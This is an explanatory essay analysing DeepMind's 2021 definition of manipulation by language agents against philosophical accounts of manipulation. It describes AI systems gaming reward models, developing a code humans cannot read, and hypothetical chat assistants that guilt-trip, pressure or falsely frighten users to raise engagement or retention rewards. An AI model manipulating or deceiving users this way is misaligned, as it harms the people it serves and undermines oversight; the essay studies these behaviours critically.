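# Defining manipulation of users by language agents without attributing intent

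## What is manipulation, and how had philosophers defined it before 2021?

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do, think or feel something without forcing them or giving them honest reasons. Most people can recognise it, but defining it is much harder, and until recently philosophers seldom treated everyday manipulation as a subject in its own right. It came up mostly in medical ethics, where a patient's consent may not count if a doctor got it by manipulation, and then in arguments about advertising, politics and online platforms.

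The philosopher Robert Noggle opens *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with an ordinary case. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Noggle doesn't specify the choice, so suppose Tonya plans to take a job in another city and Irving wants her to stay. Irving has tried giving her reasons, without success, and is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, or warn her that her friends will disapprove or that he will sulk.

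Each of these tactics could reasonably be called manipulation, though Noggle allows that the details can change the verdict. If Tonya were planning something seriously immoral, for example, making her feel guilty about it might be fair. It is harder to say what the tactics have in common. "Influence that uses neither force nor argument" is too broad a definition, because it includes wearing a good suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. Noggle calls the question of what makes influence manipulative the identification question, and separates it from the evaluation question of whether and why manipulation is wrong.

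### A paper about systems that only write

In March 2021, Kenton, Everitt and four colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed a definition of manipulation for language agents in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They tried to answer the identification question for machines, but not the moral one. By a language agent they meant a machine learning system that acts only by producing text for a person to read. Their examples included the large language model GPT-3 and programs that learn to play text-based games. They contrasted language agents with delegate agents, which act in the world on someone's behalf, as a cleaning robot does. They admitted that the line is fuzzy, since anyone could wire a language agent's output to a motor. Earlier safety research had mostly dealt with delegate agents, perhaps on the assumption that a system that only talks can do little serious harm, and they wanted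 to challenge that assumption.

They were concerned with the unplanned harm that can result when designers make a mistake in specifying what a system should do. They set aside malicious use, such as a person using a language model to spread disinformation or to defraud employers with machine-written job applications.

Designers choose a quantity, called the objective, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the language agent to improve it. They do not write out the agent's behaviour rule by rule. For a model like GPT-3, the objective is a loss, a measure of error. The procedure hides the last word of a stretch of web text, has the system predict it, and adjusts the system to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the objective is a reward, which rises when the system does something the designers chose to reward, such as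 winning a game or writing a summary that people prefer.

Misspecification is a gap between what a designer wanted and what the data, objective or training process specifies. Web text contains prejudice and factual errors, and a system that predicts it well will reproduce some of both. Misspecified rewards can have stranger effects. Kenton and colleagues described an experiment in which a system learned to negotiate by bargaining with copies of itself. The reward counted successful deals but did not penalize abandoning human language, and the system developed a private code that worked in bargaining with its earlier versions but that people could not understand. In another experiment, a system wrote summaries and received its reward from a second model that had learned to imitate human ratings. The system eventually produced summaries that the second model scored highly but people scored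 low.

Suppose a language agent's objective depends on how a person responds to its text, for instance on whether they approve of it. Text that flatters or frightens someone into approving can then score as well as text that deserves approval. Kenton and colleagues feared that manipulation could arise this way without any designer intending it.

"Alignment of Language Agents" draws on the summer 2020 edition of Noggle's article to define manipulation. It adapts seven of the ten tactics Irving uses in the article's example, replacing Irving with a language agent, and adopts three accounts of what manipulation is. Noggle has since revised the article substantially, most recently on 31 March 2026, and the revision affects how convincing the three accounts look.

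### Going around reason

On the bypassing account, manipulation gets people to act without going through their rational deliberation. Kenton and colleagues credited this account to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in the 1980s that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A robber who threatens someone with a gun is coercing them, because the threat changes their options.

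Subliminal advertising, as people popularly imagine it, is the best case for this account. If a message to drink Coke, flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, really did send viewers to the shop, nobody would have deliberated about anything and nearly everybody would call it manipulation. (It almost certainly does not work that well.)

None of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from deliberating. If he makes her feel guilty about leaving, she can still weigh the guilt against the salary. So if "bypass" is read literally, the account misses the cases that raised the question. A natural fix is to count any non-rational influence on deliberation as manipulation. But then wearing a suit to an interview is manipulation, because one day's outfit is poor evidence of what a person is like. Graphic warnings about smoking would count too. So would many appeals to the Golden Rule, which work by getting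 people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Letting some emotions count as reasons would exempt the Golden Rule appeals, but it leaves open which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is roughly what the definition was meant to settle.

Kenton and colleagues reported the complaints that the bypassing account of manipulation is too broad and that the meaning of "bypassing" is unclear. They did not mention the opposite worry, that on a strict reading almost nothing qualifies as manipulation. For language agents, this is arguably more pressing than the worry about breadth, because a person has to read an agent's text for it to have any effect, and reading already engages the mind to some degree.

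Noggle's revision of *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes its largest changes here. In the summer 2022 edition, the heading for this family of views was "Manipulation as Bypassing Reason". It is now "Bypassing or Undermining Reason", and the added part covers philosophers who think manipulation makes deliberation worse rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo's 2025 version is the most developed. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. This fits the guilt trip far better than bypassing did, since Irving needs Tonya to think about her guilt and give it more weight than it deserves. Noggle's reservation is that "reasons" has several senses. Moral reasons can differ from prudential ones, and the reasons a person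 has can differ from those she thinks she has. The view is difficult to evaluate until someone specifies which reasons manipulation interferes with.

### Trickery

Noggle's 1996 paper is the main source of the trickery account. He argued that there are ideals for mental states. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. In his view, manipulating people means trying to make their mental states fall short of these ideals, and deception is the special case in which the faulty state is a belief.

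The standard illustration is Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief to mislead Othello and uses insinuation to give him a false belief about his wife, Desdemona, and a baseless jealous rage. Othello deliberates throughout, but on this account his deliberation does not protect him because it relies on that belief and that rage. Irving would be doing the same on a smaller scale if he falsely told Tonya that the new city was dangerous, or if he talked her into dreading a real but minor risk.

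In 2014, Anne Barnhill added the condition that the target falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or probably not in the present context. A friend who exaggerates a danger to keep someone away from it seems not to be manipulating them under this definition, but would be under Noggle's 1996 version.

The philosophers in this camp also disagree about whose standards decide that a state is faulty. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills, in a 1995 paper on political manipulation, used the influencer's own standards. Others, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard, and Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. If Irving sincerely but wrongly believes that the city is dangerous, his sincerity clears him under the influencer's standard but not under the objective one. The difference is minor between two people, but it could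 decide every case involving a language agent, because the influencer's standard applies only if the system holds opinions about which beliefs are true and which emotions are fitting.

Blunter tactics, such as emotional blackmail, are counterexamples to the trickery account. Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she goes, and he means it. She believes him, feels sad at the prospect, and stays. Her belief is true and her sadness fits the situation, so it is hard to find a faulty mental state, yet emotional blackmail is a clear case of manipulation. Charm, nagging and peer pressure cause the same difficulty.

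### Pressure

The pressure account does best with those remaining cases. It defines manipulation as imposing a penalty on people for not doing what the manipulator wants. This places manipulation in the middle of a scale that runs from rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in a 1986 book on informed consent. They described a doctor who makes it plain that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated and agrees to take it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

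Michael Kligman and Charles Culver later proposed that coercion, at the upper end of the scale, begins where the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. Threatening someone with a gun meets this test, but sulking does not.

The pressure account doesn't cover Iago's manipulation of Othello. Iago doesn't penalize Othello for continuing to trust Desdemona, and his scheme depends on Othello feeling no pressure from him. Noggle also points out that hardly any of the philosophers he groups under this account thought that all manipulation was pressure. Faden and her co-authors counted deception, indoctrination and seduction as manipulative too. So the pressure account is partly a simplification for ease of explanation. Its supporters claim that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation, not that it is necessary.

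Trickery and pressure each cover cases the other misses, so a definition can join them with an "or". Joel Rudinow did roughly that in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses of manipulation. He defined it as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Kenton and colleagues cited him and did the same, listing bypassed deliberation, faulty states and pressure as alternative causes. Such a list matches examples well, but it doesn't explain why a dropped handkerchief and a sulk both count as manipulation, so it gives little guidance about tactics that nobody thought to list. This gap is more serious when the influencer is a system whose methods its designers may not foresee.

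Philosophers have kept working on the gap since 2021, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reports two different outcomes. One is Noggle's own proposal, from a 2025 book, that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, and in pressure it is akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. Tonya, for example, still thinks she ought to take the job but gives in to Irving's threat. This account unifies the cases, but if Tonya decides on reflection that the friendship matters more to her than the job, she has made no obvious mistake, and it seems to follow that Irving's threat did not manipulate her. Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

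Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gave up on necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees and no sharp boundary separates manipulation from other influence. Felicia Ackerman had argued something similar thirty years before. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, only doubts that the everyday notion can be defined precisely, and he thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. If Cohen is right, every short definition, including DeepMind's, will misclassify some cases, so a definition should be judged by whether its errors are tolerable for its purpose.

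### Hidden influence

Another account, which the 2021 paper does not mention by name, has strongly influenced writing about technology. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert when people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. It must also be intentional. On this view, people expect to be influenced by things they don't notice, such as the weather or the lighting in a shop, but they don't expect someone to be arranging that influence.

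The account handles subtle cases well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to steer a patient neither lies nor applies pressure, and the patient will probably never notice its effect. The account also offers an explanation of why manipulation is bad. People who cannot see an influence cannot weigh it or resist it, so the decision is less their own. Susser and colleagues consider this damage to autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss.

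The hidden-influence account has trouble with tactics that everyone can see. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. Defenders of the account reply that if you can see the pressure and cannot resist it, you have been coerced, and if you can see it and could have resisted, you made up your own mind, though for bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it excludes nagging, open guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which people ordinarily call manipulation. Some philosophers have tried to include these tactics by requiring only that the manipulator's real intentions be hidden, but the teenager's intentions aren't hidden either.

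Noggle classifies this view as a version of the bypassing account, in which the influence bypasses conscious reasoning. The view may therefore have entered DeepMind's 2021 definition indirectly, since *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes that definition's mention of bypassed deliberation to include covert messaging. The definition did not adopt the view's requirement of intention.

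### Definitions with a person inside

Nearly all of these definitions, not only the one by Susser et al., require a person with aims. Noggle in 1996 defined manipulation as an attempt. Kligman and Culver referred to the manipulator's "primary intent", and Hanna and Renzo both used "intentional" or "intentionally". For Mills, manipulators know that the reasons they offer are bad. Barnhill's definition is an exception, since it mentions only an influence and its effect on the target. Marcia Baron relaxed the requirement by arguing that manipulators need not be aware of their intention, but her manipulator still aims to get the other person to do something.

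With adults this assumption causes few problems, because there is almost always somebody who wants something. It is harder to apply to small children, who can seem manipulative before they are capable of the complicated intentions that some theories require. With software it may fail completely. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases some target, such as purchases or time spent. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them deliberately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video recommender designed to maximise engagement. It might steer people into a long series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue whether or not they still enjoy it. Language models can also pick up manipulation from their training,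 since they learn by imitating text that people wrote, some of which is manipulative.

One can respond either that manipulation does not require a state of mind, or that it does and the algorithm therefore manipulates nobody. Noggle expects many people to dislike both answers. Kenton and colleagues gave the first answer, at least for language agents.

One argument that manipulation does not require intent starts from the victim's side, which the literature has mostly neglected. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, the philosopher Michael Klenk imagines a rewrite of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's belief seems just as flawed as in the original, and Klenk concludes that being manipulated does not depend on the manipulator's capacities. But a cyborg Iago presumably schemes as hard as the original, so the example shows only that what Iago is made of makes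 no difference. It leaves open whether his scheming does. An algorithm that has merely drifted towards whatever keeps people watching would be a harder test of Klenk's conclusion.

In another of Klenk's variations, by contrast, Othello comes to the same false belief through a bad dream, which is a misfortune but not manipulation. So the victim's state of mind cannot by itself show that he was manipulated, and a definition without intention needs something else to separate manipulation from bad luck. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Kenton and colleagues had used whether the person's response benefits the agent, which the builders of a system can often check against its objective.

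## What does the 2021 definition say, clause by clause?

Kenton and colleagues apply the word "manipulative" to a communication, not to the system that produces it. On their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if two conditions hold:

1. The person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that
   - (a) benefits the agent, and
   - (b) results from at least one of three causes:
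     - (i) the person's rational deliberation "has been bypassed";
     - (ii) the person "has adopted a faulty mental state";
     - (iii) the person is under pressure, "facing a cost from the agent" for not doing what it says.

Condition 2(a) is the benefit clause. The three causes are the bypassing clause, the faulty-state clause and the pressure clause. The logical form is:

manipulative = registered AND benefits the agent AND (bypassed OR faulty state OR pressure)

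A person "registers" a message by taking it in, even if they don't believe it or notice what it is for. Kenton and colleagues took the word from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception in animal signals.

"Responds" means that the influence has to work, so a guilt trip that the person ignores is not manipulative under the 2021 definition. This is stricter than Rudinow's 1978 analysis, which defined what it is to *attempt* to manipulate someone. The cause also has to explain the response, so if someone picks up a false belief from a chatbot but acts for an unrelated reason, the 2021 definition does not apply.

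Only the pressure clause specifies that the agent causes the problem, which leaves a small gap. Read literally, the faulty-state clause covers a man who keeps talking after a neutral "Goodbye" because films have taught him that chatbots get lonely. He registers the "Goodbye", responds in a way that may benefit the agent, and does so because of a false belief. Kenton and colleagues presumably didn't mean to include him. The examples below therefore use the more sensible reading, that the agent's message has to bring about the faulty state or the bypassing.

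### Three causes and an "or"

One of Rudinow's cases, which Noggle (2021) quotes at length in *Manipulation in Politics*, shows why a single cause is not enough. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to let him in. Half an hour later the police bring him back, report that they talked him down, and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him.

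Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith tried to manipulate both the police and the officer, and succeeded. Smith used a different method on each. The police falsely believe that Smith is a suicide risk. The officer knows what Smith is doing, since Smith told him in advance, but no longer has a workable way to refuse. An account of manipulation based on faulty mental states therefore covers only the police, and an account based on pressure covers only the officer. A subliminal advertisement, if one worked, could fit neither account, since the viewer need not believe anything false and faces no penalty for staying thirsty.

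Rudinow at first listed pressure separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then included it under "weakness" because he concluded that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

The 2021 pressure clause covers any cost the agent imposes, however easily the person could bear it. It has no upper limit either, so it also covers threats severe enough for philosophers to call them coercion. Suppose a tutoring program keeps the next exercise locked until the student finishes the current one, and its reward rises with each finished exercise. Read literally, the definition implies that a student who finishes in order to unlock the next exercise is responding to manipulation.

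### The seven tactics

In each of the seven tactics that Kenton and colleagues adapted, a person wants to do A and the language agent "wants" the person to do B. The definition itself refers to benefit to the agent instead of what the agent "wants". Kenton and colleagues do not say which tactics match which clauses, but most of the matches are fairly easy to work out.

| Tactic | Most plausible clause | Doubt |
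|---|---|---|
| Charm: praise, compliments or superficial sympathy | None clearly | Praise can be true, and it imposes no cost |
| Guilt trip: making the person feel bad for preferring A | Faulty state | The guilt may be deserved |
| Negging: making people feel bad about themselves and implying that A confirms it | Faulty state | The criticism may be fair |
| Peer pressure: suggesting that friends would disapprove of A | Faulty state, if the suggestion is false | If it is true, the cost comes from the friends |
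| Gaslighting: making people doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the agent's | Faulty state | Little, unless their judgment really is poor |
| Threatening to withdraw from the interaction | Pressure | The person may not care |
| Playing on fears about A | Faulty state, if the fear is excessive | A may really be dangerous |

Charm, the first tactic on the 2021 paper's list, may satisfy none of the three clauses. It does not seem to involve trickery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves it out of its paradigm cases of pressure, which are emotional blackmail, nagging and peer pressure. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that charm does not seem to bypass rationality. Superficial sympathy fits the definition more easily, because a user who thinks that the agent cares about her probably has a false belief. Accurate praise that puts her in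 an agreeable mood counts only if any non-rational influence bypasses deliberation, and on that reading wearing a smart suit to a job interview counts too.

Peer pressure causes a different problem. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, they are also the ones who will reject him if he refuses. A language agent can only report what the friends will think, and the pressure clause requires a cost *from the agent*. The faulty-state clause covers a false report, but no clause obviously covers a true one. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article had Irving "point out" how Tonya's choice would look to her friends, which suggests that he was telling the truth. Widening the pressure clause to include any cost the agent mentions would make a doctor's honest warning count as pressure. It seems better to treat a true and relevant report about one's friends as information,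 even if it is unwelcome.

Kenton and colleagues themselves suggest that if A is dangerous, playing on the person's fears should perhaps not count as manipulation. The faulty-state clause can allow for this, since fear in proportion to a real danger is not faulty.

The 2021 paper leaves out three of the encyclopedia's ten tactics: exaggerating the pros and cons, inducing a misleading emotional state, and doing someone a small favour so that they feel obliged to comply. The first two fit the faulty-state clause. The favour is harder to place. If an assistant does some unrequested extra work and then asks for a five-star rating, the user's gratitude may be reasonable, she faces no penalty, and she can think the request over as long as she likes.

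### A conversation that should have ended

Suppose a company trains a chat assistant with a reward that increases with session length. A user, Dana, types that she is going to bed. The assistant replies that it had been looking forward to the rest of the evening, and that she always leaves when it needs company. Dana feels guilty and stays another twenty minutes.

Dana read the reply, so she registered something. Her twenty minutes raise the reward, so her response benefits the agent. If the assistant has no feelings to hurt, her guilt is misplaced and rests on a false belief, which satisfies the faulty-state clause. The reply is therefore manipulative. It is less clear whether the other two causes apply, because Dana did think about whether to stay, and an unpleasant feeling may not count as a "cost from the agent". Neither doubt changes the result, because one cause is enough.

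In the first variation, Dana shuts her laptop before the reply appears and opens it again ten minutes later because she wrongly thinks she forgot to ask something. Because she never saw the reply, it is not manipulative, even though a false belief made the session longer.

Suppose instead that the user reads the same reply, dismisses it and goes to bed. Under the definition, the reply is no longer manipulative, because she did not respond in a way that benefits the agent. Most people would still call it an attempt at manipulation. The definition has no category for attempts, so a company that wants to find such replies before they work on anyone would need to add one.

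A reply can meet every other clause and still fail the benefit clause. Suppose Dana feels guilty and stays, as in the original story, but the company rewards the assistant only for correct answers, and the assistant picked up its plaintive tone from web text. Her extra twenty minutes do nothing for the assistant's objective, so under the definition, the reply counts as an error rather than manipulation, even though its effect on Dana is the same.

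None of the three causes applies if we restore the original reward and the assistant truthfully mentions that Dana has not saved the document she was editing. She stays to save it, which benefits the agent, but she is acting on a good reason that she understands. The reminder is not manipulative, even if training produced it only because reminders lengthen sessions.

The behaviour still counts as manipulation if one cause is replaced with another. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Dana that it will delete the story they have been writing together unless she finishes the chapter tonight. She believes it, weighs it up and stays. Her belief isn't faulty and her deliberation isn't bypassed, but the pressure clause applies. The bypassing clause is harder to illustrate with text. Perhaps the assistant answers her "goodnight" with a quick quiz question, and she replies out of habit before considering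 whether to stay.

Guilt does not always satisfy the faulty-state clause, either. If Dana promised her sister that she would finish a wedding speech tonight, and the assistant reminds her of the promise, her guilt is deserved. Klenk notes that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. He infers that nobody can reliably classify such a sentence without considering its motivation or origin, such as the speaker's intention. In Dana's case, the missing fact is whether she made the promise, which one can check without knowing the assistant's intentions. But Klenk is right that the words alone are not enough, so a program that reads only the assistant's text cannot reliably tell whether such a reminder is manipulative.

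The 2021 definition has a pressure clause and a benefit clause, and the common shorthand for manipulation, "bypassing rational agency or exploiting weaknesses", leaves out both. Without the pressure clause, the shorthand misses the threat to delete Dana's story, unless being fond of a story counts as a weakness. Without the benefit clause, it would count the plaintive reply as manipulation even when the assistant's objective ignores session length. "Exploiting weaknesses" is closer to Rudinow's final definition than to DeepMind's.

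### Conditions the definition omits

Kenton and colleagues state explicitly that the definition does not require the agent to intend anything. It also does not require the agent to say anything false. Everything the assistant said about deleting the story was true.

The 2021 definition doesn't require secrecy either. Dana may see what the plaintive reply is for and feel guilty anyway. Klenk describes a commercial equivalent known as a "roach motel", a service so tiring to cancel that customers often give up, even though they know what is happening to them. He also has a moral argument against making secrecy part of the definition. If manipulation had to be hidden, exposing it would end it, which invites the response that potential victims should get better at spotting it. He thinks regulators should deal with the manipulator's behaviour instead.

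Kenton and colleagues did not adopt Barnhill's condition about the target's self-interest, so the person need not end up worse off. If the assistant guilt-trips Dana into finishing a tax return due at midnight, its message is still manipulative even though it saves her a fine. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. Suppose the assistant's reward rises when users eat better. If the message makes him more ashamed than one meal deserves, and he changes his diet as a result, the definition counts it as manipulation however much his health improves.

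Carroll and colleagues interpret the three causes as "specific notions of harm". This need not conflict with a person being better off overall, because she can still have lost something if a message bypassed her judgment. The definition does not require any other loss.

Finally, manipulation in this sense need not be morally wrong. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know when it occurs, "so that if appropriate we can mitigate it". The philosopher Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues for leaving moral judgment out of definitions of manipulation in general. If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, then calling something manipulation only repeats the charge that it is wrong. If the word refers to objective facts about a situation, those facts can be reasons for condemning it. Such a definition also allows for cases where manipulation may not be wrong, such as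 the encyclopedia's example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb.

### Is it too broad?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a great deal because it omits so many conditions. They mention graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which may do the viewer good. They include such cases because, from a safety or security point of view, they would rather be aware of each of these behaviours, even the beneficial ones.

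Kenton and colleagues are less comfortable with how their definition treats entertainment. It seems to include a story that plays on the reader's emotions, a joke that works by briefly creating a false belief, and anything with an unexpected plot twist. The benefit clause does not exclude these if the storyteller's reward depends on ratings, because a reader who enjoys being misled by a twist may rate the story highly. They suggest that some of these cases might fall outside the definition if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment, but they call the definition's breadth "a notable downside".

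The definition has no exception for entertainment, so the suggestion has to rely on one of the existing clauses. It works fairly well for sad stories. A reader who weeps for Desdemona knows that she is a character in a play, and it is hard to say what is faulty about the reader's sadness. It works less well for jokes and plot twists, because the audience still has to believe the wrong thing for a moment, even after a clear warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another answer, that playing on emotions in drama, or misdirection in games, is manipulation but is not wrong at all. This fits the definition, which is morally neutral.

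Klenk thinks the breadth is a serious fault. If too many things count as manipulation, he argues, we lose our sense of what manipulation is, and designers who try to avoid it may have to meet too many requirements. The "or" makes this worse, because a definition that accepts any of several criteria risks including the false positives of each. Engineers trying to prevent manipulation also still need to know which kind they are dealing with, because the remedies differ. A disclaimer might help against hidden influence but may do nothing against other kinds.

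Kenton and colleagues wanted to detect manipulation, where a false alarm may waste only a few minutes of somebody's time but a missed case could leave a harmful pattern in place for millions of users. Klenk is writing about design requirements, where each false alarm bars a product from doing something harmless. A storytelling assistant that followed the definition strictly could hardly surprise its readers. His objection seems right for design, and it has some force for monitoring too, since reviewers who receive an alert about every joke will soon stop reading the alerts.

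The safety argument has another weakness, which Klenk does not mention: the definition is broad but still misses cases. It includes plot twists, but it excludes a guilt trip that fails, accurate flattery that succeeds, and a plaintive reply from an assistant whose objective ignores session length. Someone who wants to know about every case has more reason to worry about these omissions than to defend the inclusion of jokes.

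Klenk's own criterion is not clearly narrower than the 2021 definition. He proposes that influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. For a machine, he allows us to consider the function of its output instead. In the earlier example, the assistant reminds Dana about her unsaved document because reminders lengthen sessions. The reminder gives her a good reason to stay, but that is not its function, so Klenk's criterion seems to count it as manipulation, while the 2021 definition does not. His criterion would probably also count a plot twist written for ratings.

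A simpler fix would be to keep the 2021 definition and record which clause each case satisfies. This would address Klenk's complaint that different kinds of manipulation need different remedies. A company could then ban its assistant from penalizing users for leaving but still let it tell stories with surprise endings.

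## Why was intent left out, and what is lost without it?

A company that records which clause each message satisfies knows what happened to the user, but not whether the assistant was trying to make it happen. Most philosophers would want to know that before calling anything manipulation. Kenton and colleagues address intent in a few sentences of their section on manipulation, and most of their reasons come from the paper's earlier discussion of a different problem.

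Intent alignment is the problem of building an agent that intends to do what a person wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed separating it from the problem of making the agent competent. An agent that is trying to help may still get things wrong, but only by mistake, which might rule out the most damaging behaviour. Kenton and colleagues saw three obstacles. Nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something. Asking the system what it was trying to do would not settle the question, since nobody would know whether to trust the answer. (A model that has learned to win approval will probably say it is trying to help, whether or not it is.) It was also unclear whether the systems of the time had intentions at all.

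Kenton and colleagues defined deception without reference to intent before doing the same for manipulation. Researchers on animal communication distinguish intentional deception, in which the signaller intends to give the receiver a false belief, from functional deception, which requires no such intention. Kenton and colleagues adopted the functional kind because attributing intent to existing AI systems is difficult and may remain so for future ones.

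These are mostly reasons to think that intent is hard to detect, and they do not show that manipulation can happen without it. Referees often can't tell whether a footballer dived or fell, but a dive still differs from a fall because the player meant to go down.

Whether it matters that intent is hard to measure depends on what the definition is for. Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging a definition of manipulation. Under the narrow standard, a definition only has to cover all the cases and nothing else, so the difficulty of measuring intent is irrelevant. The broad standard also includes practical and moral considerations, such as whether engineers can apply the definition. Klenk does not choose between them, but he thinks doubts about whether generative AI has intentions give designers a reason to prefer a definition that does not mention intent. Kenton and colleagues wanted to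 find and reduce manipulation, so it is fairer to judge their definition by the broad standard.

### What Baron's argument supports

In the section on manipulation, Kenton and colleagues add one philosophical argument. They cite Baron's 2014 chapter for the claim that human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate, and they believe that a language agent does not need such an intent either.

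People can have intentions they are not aware of, so a definition of manipulation can drop the requirement of awareness and still require intent. Carroll and colleagues read Baron as requiring that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. The title of Baron's chapter, "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation", also suggests that she still considered the manipulator's state of mind relevant, since *mens rea* is the criminal law's term for a guilty state of mind.

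Suppose a son wants his elderly mother to sell her house. Whenever she hesitates, he brings up her last fall, until she is far more frightened than the risk justifies. He would sincerely deny manipulating her, because he believes he is worried about her. In Baron's view, as described by Carroll and colleagues, the son can still be manipulating her, because he wants the sale and is careless about how he gets it. If he were merely tactless and had no aim, his remarks might frighten her just as much, but Baron's account would not apply.

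Baron supports the claim that an agent need not intend *to manipulate*, but not a definition that leaves out state of mind entirely. The benefit clause can partly replace the aim, because the agent's objective determines what counts as success, but nothing in the 2021 definition replaces the recklessness.

An earlier paper by Baron, from 2003, doesn't help either. It describes manipulativeness as a vice, an excess in how much, in what ways and for what ends someone tries to influence others. This account also allows for unaware manipulators, because people often fail to notice their own vices. But a vice is a character trait, and it is not obvious that a language agent has a character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether excess is enough to identify manipulation. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked him to stop goes too far in trying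 to influence that person, but he isn't manipulating anyone.

### An agent that "wants"

Kenton and colleagues define manipulation without referring to the agent's state of mind. Oddly, the seven tactics they present before the definition all involve a language agent that "wants" the human to do B.

Their paper contains a possible excuse, in a passage about diagrams that researchers use to work out a system's incentives. They say that anyone who models a system this way adopts what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. This means treating the system as an agent that pursues an objective, provided that doing so predicts its behaviour well. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to the objective in any obvious way. Someone playing against a chess program may think "it wants my rook" and defend the rook, without any opinion about whether the program has a mind. Similarly,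 "the agent wants the human to do B" could mean that people can predict what the agent will write by assuming it is trying to bring about B.

Kenton and colleagues do not apply the intentional stance to their own examples. If successful prediction is enough to justify saying that a system "wants" something, it should also be enough to justify saying that it "intends" something. An assistant might flatter users who respond to flattery, frighten users who respond to fear, and stop as soon as they comply. We can easily predict its behaviour if we suppose that it intends to make them comply. The definition could have kept intent in this thin sense. Carroll and colleagues use a similar sense, in which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say explicitly that this makes no claim about machine minds or moral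 status.

There is still a practical argument for leaving thin intent out. The 2021 definition applies to single communications, and one message is rarely enough to show whether the stance predicts a system well. A reviewer with one transcript, the user's response and the training objective has at least a chance of applying the definition. To establish thin intent, the reviewer would need many transcripts, preferably from situations where different tactics work.

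### Manipulation by accident

The main objection to leaving out intent comes from judging messages one at a time. Some learning systems explore, occasionally choosing an action at random to find out whether it works better than their usual choice, so they can manipulate someone by chance.

Suppose the assistant in a fitness app handles cancellations. It scores 1 if the user is still subscribed a week later and 0 otherwise. A user named Leo asks to cancel. The assistant can confirm the cancellation, offer him a discount, or falsely warn him that people who quit lose all their fitness within two weeks and never get it back. Once in every hundred replies, it picks at random instead of using its predictions. Its reply to Leo is one of these, and it happens to pick the warning. He believes the warning and stays subscribed.

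Leo read the warning, he stayed because of a false belief, and this raised the assistant's score. The warning is therefore manipulative under the 2021 definition, although the assistant did not choose it for its effect on him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even the strictest possible definition that doesn't mention intent seems somewhat too lax. Such a definition would require the behaviour to be covert and harmful, and would require the system's objective to reward it. But it would still count something that the system did "accidentally" while exploring and does not do consistently.

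The 2021 definition partly addresses this, because its benefit clause excludes many random messages. If the warning had annoyed Leo into cancelling faster, it would not have counted. But the warning worked, and the clause requires only that the person's response benefited the agent, not that the agent sent the message *because* of that benefit. Since the imaginary definition already includes an incentive, pointing to the benefit clause does not answer the objection.

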